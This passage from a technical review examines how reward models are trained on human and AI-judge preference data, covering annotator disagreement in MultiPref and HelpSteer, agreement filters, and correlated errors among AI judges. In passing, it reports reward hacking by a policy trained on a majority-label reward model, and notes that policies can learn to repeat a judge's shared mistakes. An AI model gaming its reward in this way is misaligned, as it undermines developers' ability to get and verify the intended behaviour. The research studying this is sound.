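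Each set needs several runs. If scores vary between runs by 1.4 points on each benchmark, the high end of the range reported earlier, detecting a 1.5-point difference in the two-benchmark average with 80% power takes seven or eight runs per set. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each set and repeat the test with the judges' roles swapped. The developer should also use both an evaluator unrelated to either judge and a program-checked test such as IFEval. For the original 10,000 Donkey pairs, both judges are reward models that have already scored every answer, so the margin-based controls would need more training runs but no new verdicts.

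## Evidence from datasets with several human annotators

Most of the filters described so far rely on AI judges. A few public datasets have verdicts from several people on each pair, so researchers can study what people disagree about and whether their split verdicts are useful for training.

### How the datasets treat disagreement

Four annotators with different levels of expertise judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. They could call a tie or say whether their preference was clear or slight. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

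NVIDIA filtered much of the disagreement out of its HelpSteer datasets. For the second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the pairs. In total, they and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations.

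Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines and human checks account for some of the increase, but keeping only the three closest ratings raises agreement automatically. When five people each pick one of two answers, at least three always agree, so selecting three matching choices would produce unanimity even if everyone chose at random. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded annotations and compared preferences between answers, the kappa was only 0.389, and annotators disagreed on 24% of the pairs.

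*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule for 40,476 pairs. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If five people give scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the first three. Their average rounds to −2, so the dataset records that the first answer is better. The final label does not show that two of the five people preferred the second answer.

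For reward-model training, this procedure acts as an agreement filter, leaving only pairs for which the three retained annotators chose the same winner. If they disagree on the winner, their scores fall on both sides of zero and can stay within two points of each other only if each score is −1 or 1. The average then rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues do not train on pairs with a score of zero.

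Preference data labeled by several annotators can be very efficient per pair. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, which is about ten times as large, and 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. But the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the scores don't show how much the extra annotators contributed.

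### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
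| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one ambiguous case, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated the server's command prompt. Annotators could reasonably prefer either.

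Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their categories are plausible, but they describe how the answers differ, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from reading the answers. Annotators could also disagree about two answers of different lengths because their judgments were inconsistent.

Annotators' inconsistency could explain much of their disagreement. Four people with identical tastes would split on more than half of all pairs if they reversed their own choices as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Zhang and colleagues define disagreement more strictly, counting only pairs where some annotators clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other. Taste or different readings of the prompt are more likely explanations for these disagreements, which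 make up 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. They wanted to know whether the models would give the two responses in a pair closer rewards when annotators disagreed than when they agreed.

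One type of model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, scored the two answers in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The average gap was 1.34 points when annotators clearly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 when most considered the answers tied. The gaps for contested pairs were therefore closer to the gap for agreed preferences than to the gap for ties.

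Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label reduced the gap between the two answers' scores in contested pairs. It also reduced the gap in agreed pairs, so the scores still did not clearly separate the two kinds of pair. On agreed pairs in MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when trained on majority labels and 67% when trained on all the labels.

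Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by using a small reward gap to predict which pairs were contested, meaning that some annotators clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other. They measured success with AUROC, the chance of ranking a random contested pair as more contested than a random other pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
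|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Here, a reward model's margin did not predict where people would disagree, so a filter that keeps the pairs with the widest margins would keep many pairs that a panel of people would split on. In the calculated example in the previous section, by contrast, a judge's margin could largely replace a second judge because wide margins and agreement went together.

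The model in the last row of the table estimates a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. To train it, Zhang and colleagues mapped the difference between two answers' rewards to the verdicts annotators could give. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. The model learns to match the spread of verdicts on each pair, so an answer that divides people gets a high variance. The model detected contested pairs somewhat better than chance without losing accuracy. A developer could use such a model to flag divisive pairs without paying for several labels on every new pair, but training it still requires several labels per pair.

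### Using disagreement instead of discarding it

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a small workshop study, found a similar weakness. For each of 150 pairs of answers, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.802 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer and 0.572 when it had several.

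They tried to improve the model by adding a margin *m* to the Bradley–Terry loss. Llama-3 70B judged each training pair *n* = 10 times, and *v* is the number of verdicts for the first answer:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-m\big), \qquad m = \frac{|v-n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote 0.4 and a tie 0, so the loss requires a wider reward gap when the verdicts agree more. The correlation rose to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers and barely changed on the others. But repeated verdicts from one AI model measure that model's consistency, which may be a poor measure of how people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for their own model but used a ready-made model as the baseline, so the margin may not account for the whole gain.

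*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model using the agreement between human annotators in the MultiPref dataset. If annotators split 4–0 on one pair of responses and 3–1 on another, ordinary Bradley–Terry training teaches the model to score the winner higher in both pairs. ResponseRank also teaches it to put a wider gap between the scores in the first pair. Over 30 runs, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. ResponseRank matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

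This is some of the best evidence that human agreement makes reward models more efficient per pair, and the method achieves this without removing the 3–1 pairs. The result is much less encouraging per label, because labeling 70 pairs four times each takes 280 labels, which could instead cover 280 different pairs. A signal that needs fewer labels would help, but annotators' ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did not help either.

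*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels and found mixed effects on accuracy. With MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on a second benchmark (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, soft labels gave slightly higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

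The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with reinforcement learning and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. With the majority-label reward model, the policy's quality soon fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. Quality held up better with the soft-label model. The two reward models had performed about equally well at picking the best of several answers, so that kind of test would not have revealed the problem. Reward models trained on agreement-filtered data could have the same weakness, because their labels also contain no record of dissent, but Fang and colleagues did not test one.

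The same paper also identifies a problem with reward models that estimate a variance. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variance. Its solution is to also label each answer roughly as good, normal or bad. With these labels, the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on MultiPref rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about answer quality that those models supplied.

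### Unanimous labels against single labels

Experiments that directly compare training on unanimous human labels with training on all the labels seem to be very rare. The closest is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and Nie and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on three versions of the labels. They tested pointwise models, which score each reply separately, and pairwise models, which read both together. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where all three annotators agreed, and the number of verdicts and training examples per 1,000 pairs.

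| Training labels | Verdicts needed | Training examples | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 3,000 | about 500 or fewer | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 3,000 | 3,000 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Nie and colleagues do not report the number of unanimous pairs, so the figure of 500 is an estimate. The trained models matched 59% to 62% of randomly chosen labels and 71% to 73% of unanimous ones. If the models matched the majority label on at least half of the split pairs, unanimous pairs make up at most about half of all pairs.

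By that estimate, the unanimous set gave about the same accuracy as the single labels and had at most half as many training examples, but it required three times as many verdicts. For a developer who pays human annotators, single labels are better value here. The experiment also didn't test a random subset of the same size as the unanimous set. Training improved accuracy by only four to six points, so half of the single labels might have done just as well.

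Unanimous labels were more useful for testing. The pointwise model trained on them improved by 4.0 points when tested on unanimous pairs but did not improve when tested on randomly chosen labels. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They required stricter agreement when annotators judged whether the chatbot should send an image and whether the image prompt suited the conversation.

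### Filtering people instead of pairs

A developer can also look for unreliable annotators, which does not require several labels on the same pair. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose this for chatbot users who sometimes see two answers and choose one. Their method takes the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Let *p* be the share of people who would prefer the stronger model's answer to a prompt. A user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, then picks it with probability

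$$P(\text{stronger}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

For example, suppose *p* averages 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 would pick the stronger model about 37 times, and one with 0.2 about 27 times. An expectation-maximisation procedure, like the one behind Dawid–Skene, estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each user probably is. The developer trains only on the most attentive users' labels.

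Cai and Li simulated 400 users who labelled 50 pairs each. Users followed the scores of a Skywork reward model when they were attentive and chose at random otherwise. In one population, 80% of users were attentive almost all the time and the rest rarely were. In the other, users' attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 0.75. Cai and Li then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and measured how often it beat the original.

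| Prompts | Simulated users | Win rate, all users | Win rate, most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Smooth variation | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Smooth variation | 67% | 68% |

Both policies in each row started from the same 20,000 labels, so the filter improved efficiency per label as well as per pair. The filter only needs enough verdicts from each user. A stricter cut-off worked better when more of the users were inattentive.

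The filtering method depends on a visible difference between the two models that write the answers. In a further test on UltraFeedback prompts, filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64% when people would prefer the stronger model 98% of the time, and from 60% to 64% when they would prefer it 74% of the time. When both answers came from the same model, the method could not distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Knowing how attentive each user was would have raised it to 67%.

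Real users also differ in taste, which the simulation leaves out. Someone who consistently prefers short answers might choose the weaker model's answer most of the time, and the formula would treat that person as inattentive. HelpSteer2 carries a similar risk, because its quality checks removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

### When the discarded preference belongs to a minority

Dropping the pairs that annotators split on mostly wastes money if the splits come from random errors, but if they come from differences in taste, it also changes whose preferences the policy learns. Suppose 80% of people always prefer detailed answers, 20% always prefer short ones, and four randomly chosen people judge each pair. All four prefer the detailed answer in 41% of pairs and the short one in 0.16%. Keeping only the unanimous pairs turns a 4-to-1 preference for detailed answers into a 256-to-1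 preference in the training labels. Training on all the labels would keep the 4-to-1 ratio, although a model that learns a single ranking for everyone would still put the detailed answer first.

The filter also changes which topics remain in the data. Refusals are a common source of disagreement in MultiPref, so a filtered version would have fewer examples of when to refuse. The policy would still have to respond to requests that might call for refusal, and its behaviour would depend more on what it had learned from other pairs.

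Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge can favor one side when people disagree about whether a model should comply with a request. They took pairs from MultiPref in which one answer complied, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better. The AI judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, with ties for the rest. They also examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. For 21 of these, they expected people to disagree about whether to comply, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. They did not report whether the people who preferred refusals were a minority or belonged to a particular group. They also did not measure the behavior of a policy trained on the judge's verdicts, but such training would give a policy little incentive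 to refuse.

A shared model may need a common standard, even if some people dislike it. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may choose a consistent policy for contested requests, such as refusing if any users think the model should, or asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. The need for a common standard is a good reason not to let every disagreement change the model's behaviour. But such a policy can be designed to protect a minority, and neither a majority vote nor an agreement filter would produce it. The developer would have to choose the policy and label the contested pairs to match.

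The argument for a common standard is weaker for length and format, the most common sources of disagreement in HelpSteer2, because a model can write a short answer for one user and a long one for another. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest personalising models or adapting them to particular communities, instead of expecting one model to represent everyone.

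## Measurements of how independently AI judges err

Agreement between judges is strong evidence for a label only if they rarely make the same mistakes. Most of the calculations so far assumed that judges err independently. Researchers can test that assumption wherever they have trusted labels, and several groups have found that AI judges share many of their errors.

### The effective number of judges

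Suppose researchers record whether each judge was wrong (1) or right (0) on every item. The correlation between two judges' records is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Let φ be the average correlation between pairs of judges on a panel of *k*. If each record has variance *s*², the average of the *k* records has variance *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. An average over *k*<sub>eff</sub> independent judges would have variance *s*²/*k*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

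$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the panel counts as 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. At that correlation, a panel of two counts as 1.44 independent judges and a panel of three as 1.68. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it measures redundancy and doesn't directly predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

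### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets has 100 human labels, and the most common one counts as correct. The paper also tested the models on preference pairs from RewardBench. It used 1,000 items from each source.

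| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which the judges kept their measured error rates but voted independently. The real majority vote fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one. Weighting judges by accuracy or using Dawid–Skene estimation closed at most 11% of the gap. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires trusted labels.

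The results for unanimous verdicts matter most for an agreement filter. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the judges had erred independently, more than 99.9% of their unanimous labels would have been correct. The judges' average accuracy was about 67.5%. Two independent judges with that accuracy, and with errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, would agree on about 51% of items and be right on about 90% of those. A unanimous verdict from the nine real judges was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones, but it took more than four times as many verdicts per item and kept fewer items.

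Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. A panel with only the best judge from each family had an effective size of 1.93. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

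Some of this correlation could reflect differences in how hard the items are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple baseline predicts, even if nothing else connects them. *Nine Judges* partly controls for this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation after shuffling was only 0.060. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones models find hard, so difficulty could explain more of the correlation than this test suggests. The cause matters less to a developer who filters labels by agreement, because shared errors pass the filter wherever they come from.

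People seem to err more independently than AI judges. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three inference datasets. But this comparison favours people, because the human majority defines the correct answer and so can never be wrong.

These tasks also differ from most preference data. Inference questions are about meaning rather than taste, although people often disagree about them too. At least 80% of annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the MNLI items. The RewardBench pairs are closer to training data, but each has a known better answer.

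### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

The same problem appears in much larger collections of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baselines are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that err independently would choose the same ones more often than random guessing predicts.

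Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing a panel's weak judges with strong ones therefore involves a trade-off, because the judges' remaining errors may become more alike.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A policy trained on such a judge's labels would be rewarded for repeating the judge's errors.

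Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, so DMAPO's three Qwen3-8B evaluators may not have been equivalent to three independent judges.

### Cheap panels and weak judges

An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which seems to contradict these results, used a different baseline. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows the judges' chance-corrected agreement with people (kappa).

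| Question set | GPT-4 | Best member of the panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at less than a seventh of the cost. But its best member also beat GPT-4, and the panel improved on that member by at most 0.014 in kappa. GPT-4's performance also depended on its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking chatbots, where its scores correlated at 0.917 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.883 for its best members. Verga and colleagues therefore make a good case for replacing an expensive judge with several cheap ones, but a weaker case that the panel judges much better than its best member alone.

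Weak judges may still be useful if the developer wants a probability instead of a winner. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that an extra judge's verdicts can't make an ideal predictor worse on average. The predictor can reverse a judge's votes, so a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. A developer could use the resulting probabilities as soft labels and keep the pairs that an agreement filter would discard.

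Li tested this on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half of the pairs, with known answers, to calibrate the panel, which means converting its votes into accurate probabilities. Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the five best judges were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel did better than the five best judges on every benchmark, as measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where the full panel had a loss of 0.006 and the five best judges had a loss of 0.013.

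These losses look suspiciously good, however. Calibration alone raised the accuracy of the majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. It works by assigning a probability to each vote share, so it shouldn't be able to distinguish narrow majorities that are wrong from those that are right. It could reach 100% if the data always coded the better answer the same way, because the calibrated model could then predict that code whatever the votes were. In that case, the losses would be little evidence about the value of weak judges. The proof doesn't depend on these experiments, but it assumes that the relationship between the judges' votes and the right answer is already known.

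Li also gave more weight to individual comparisons that seemed more reliable, based on signals such as the annotator's English proficiency, fatigue or consistency. This had no measurable benefit on six datasets of subjective preferences. On four of them, the best signal changed the log loss by 0.0002 or less, and on the other two, weighting made predictions worse. A measure of agreement between judges was among the signals that made no difference. Li reports that estimating each judge's overall reliability, rather than the reliability of each comparison, did help.

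### Questions of taste

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used comparisons closer to ordinary preference data. They collected 27,734 pairs with human preferences and removed prompts that called for an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair. The models agreed with one another about 82% of the time but with people only 68% to 70.5% of the time.

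These figures can be used to estimate the effect of an agreement filter. If each judge matches the human choice 69.5% of the time and the two agree on 82% of pairs, the labels they agree on match the human choice about 74% of the time, because exactly one judge matches it whenever they disagree. Filtering would discard 18% of the pairs and raise the match rate by only about four points. If the judges had disagreed with the human choices independently of each other, they would have agreed on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the agreed labels would have matched.

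Human labels contain errors too, so models that agreed with each other against the annotator could sometimes have been right. But Wedgwood and colleagues found systematic differences between the models' preferences and people's. All three models tended to prefer answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favor answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty. People also liked answers about personal growth and resilience more than the models did, relative to answers about emotions and empathy.

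Judges can share a bias even when they often disagree. In *LLMAdBench*, eight AI judges compared versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Pairwise agreement was modest, with an average kappa of about 0.4, and the judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time when the two versions swapped places. Yet seven of the eight favoured putting the advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it was labelled as sponsored. People preferred the end only when the advertisement was labelled. Without a label, they preferred it late in the answer but before the end.

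Voting can average out the judges' inconsistency, but not a preference that most of them share. This may partly explain why the majority vote did worse than Qwen3-8B trained on human preferences. Part of the trained model's advantage came from learning when people call a tie. For advertisements without a label, it recognised 53% of human ties, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4.

### Legal answers

AI judges agree far more when they answer narrow questions. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes lacked the necessary information. An AI judge recorded whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule then turned these judgments into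 1,220 preference pairs.

When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from other judges' annotations, 91.7% kept their direction and 15 (1.2%) reversed. The remaining 86 presumably became ties. However, 957 of the pairs depended only on whether a response attempted an answer or declined, and the judges agreed on that 99.9% of the time. Almost all of those pairs kept their direction, which implies that only about 62% of the other 263 did. Most of the stability therefore comes from how easy refusals are to recognise. No legal experts checked the labels, so the judges could also be making the same legal mistakes.

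The training results show that consistent labels are not enough. Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train Ministral-8B, an open-weight model, to score legal answers. Training on the original pairs raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%. The chosen and rejected answers in those pairs often differed greatly in length, because refusals are short. Training on pairs rewritten to reduce this difference raised accuracy to 81.8%. The test set contained answers rewritten in the same way, which probably favoured the model trained on the rewritten pairs, but the gap is large for a change meant to leave the preferences intact.

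### What an agreement filter removes

Shared errors weaken an agreement filter. Suppose two judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors have correlation φ. When the first judge is wrong, the second is right with probability *p*(1 − φ), so the filter removes that share of the first judge's wrong labels. It also removes a share (1 − *p*)(1 − φ) of the first judge's correct labels. The table shows calculated values for judges that are right 73% of the time.

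| Correlation of errors | Pairs kept | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed | Kept labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 73% | 27% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 58% | 22% | 84% |
| 0.391 | 76% | 44% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 29% | 11% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 73% |

At the correlation measured on MNLI, the filter catches 44% of the wrong labels instead of 73%, while the second verdict costs the same. The table also shows that, for judges of a given accuracy, more agreement means more shared errors, so a high agreement rate is not a sign of good labels.

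An agreement filter removes errors particular to one judge and keeps those that all the judges share, so it can leave a smaller dataset in which a larger proportion of the errors are systematic. These may be the most harmful errors, because they don't average out over many pairs as random errors do.

Before paying for a second set of labels, a developer can use a small sample with trusted labels to check whether a second judge corrects the first or mostly repeats its mistakes. About 200 items could be enough, since the estimated effective number of judges in *Nine Judges* settled after about that many. Reducing the correlation between judges' errors can also help more than adding judges. Cutting it from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective size of a nine-judge panel from 2.2 to 3.5, which no number of extra judges could achieve at the original correlation.

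All of these studies measure labels or the accuracy of judges, and none trains a policy on the panel's labels, so they can't show how much shared errors reduce the benefit of consensus labels in training. To measure that, researchers could build two consensus sets of equal size from judges with equal accuracy but different error correlations, train the same starting policy on each, and have people compare the two resulting policies' answers.
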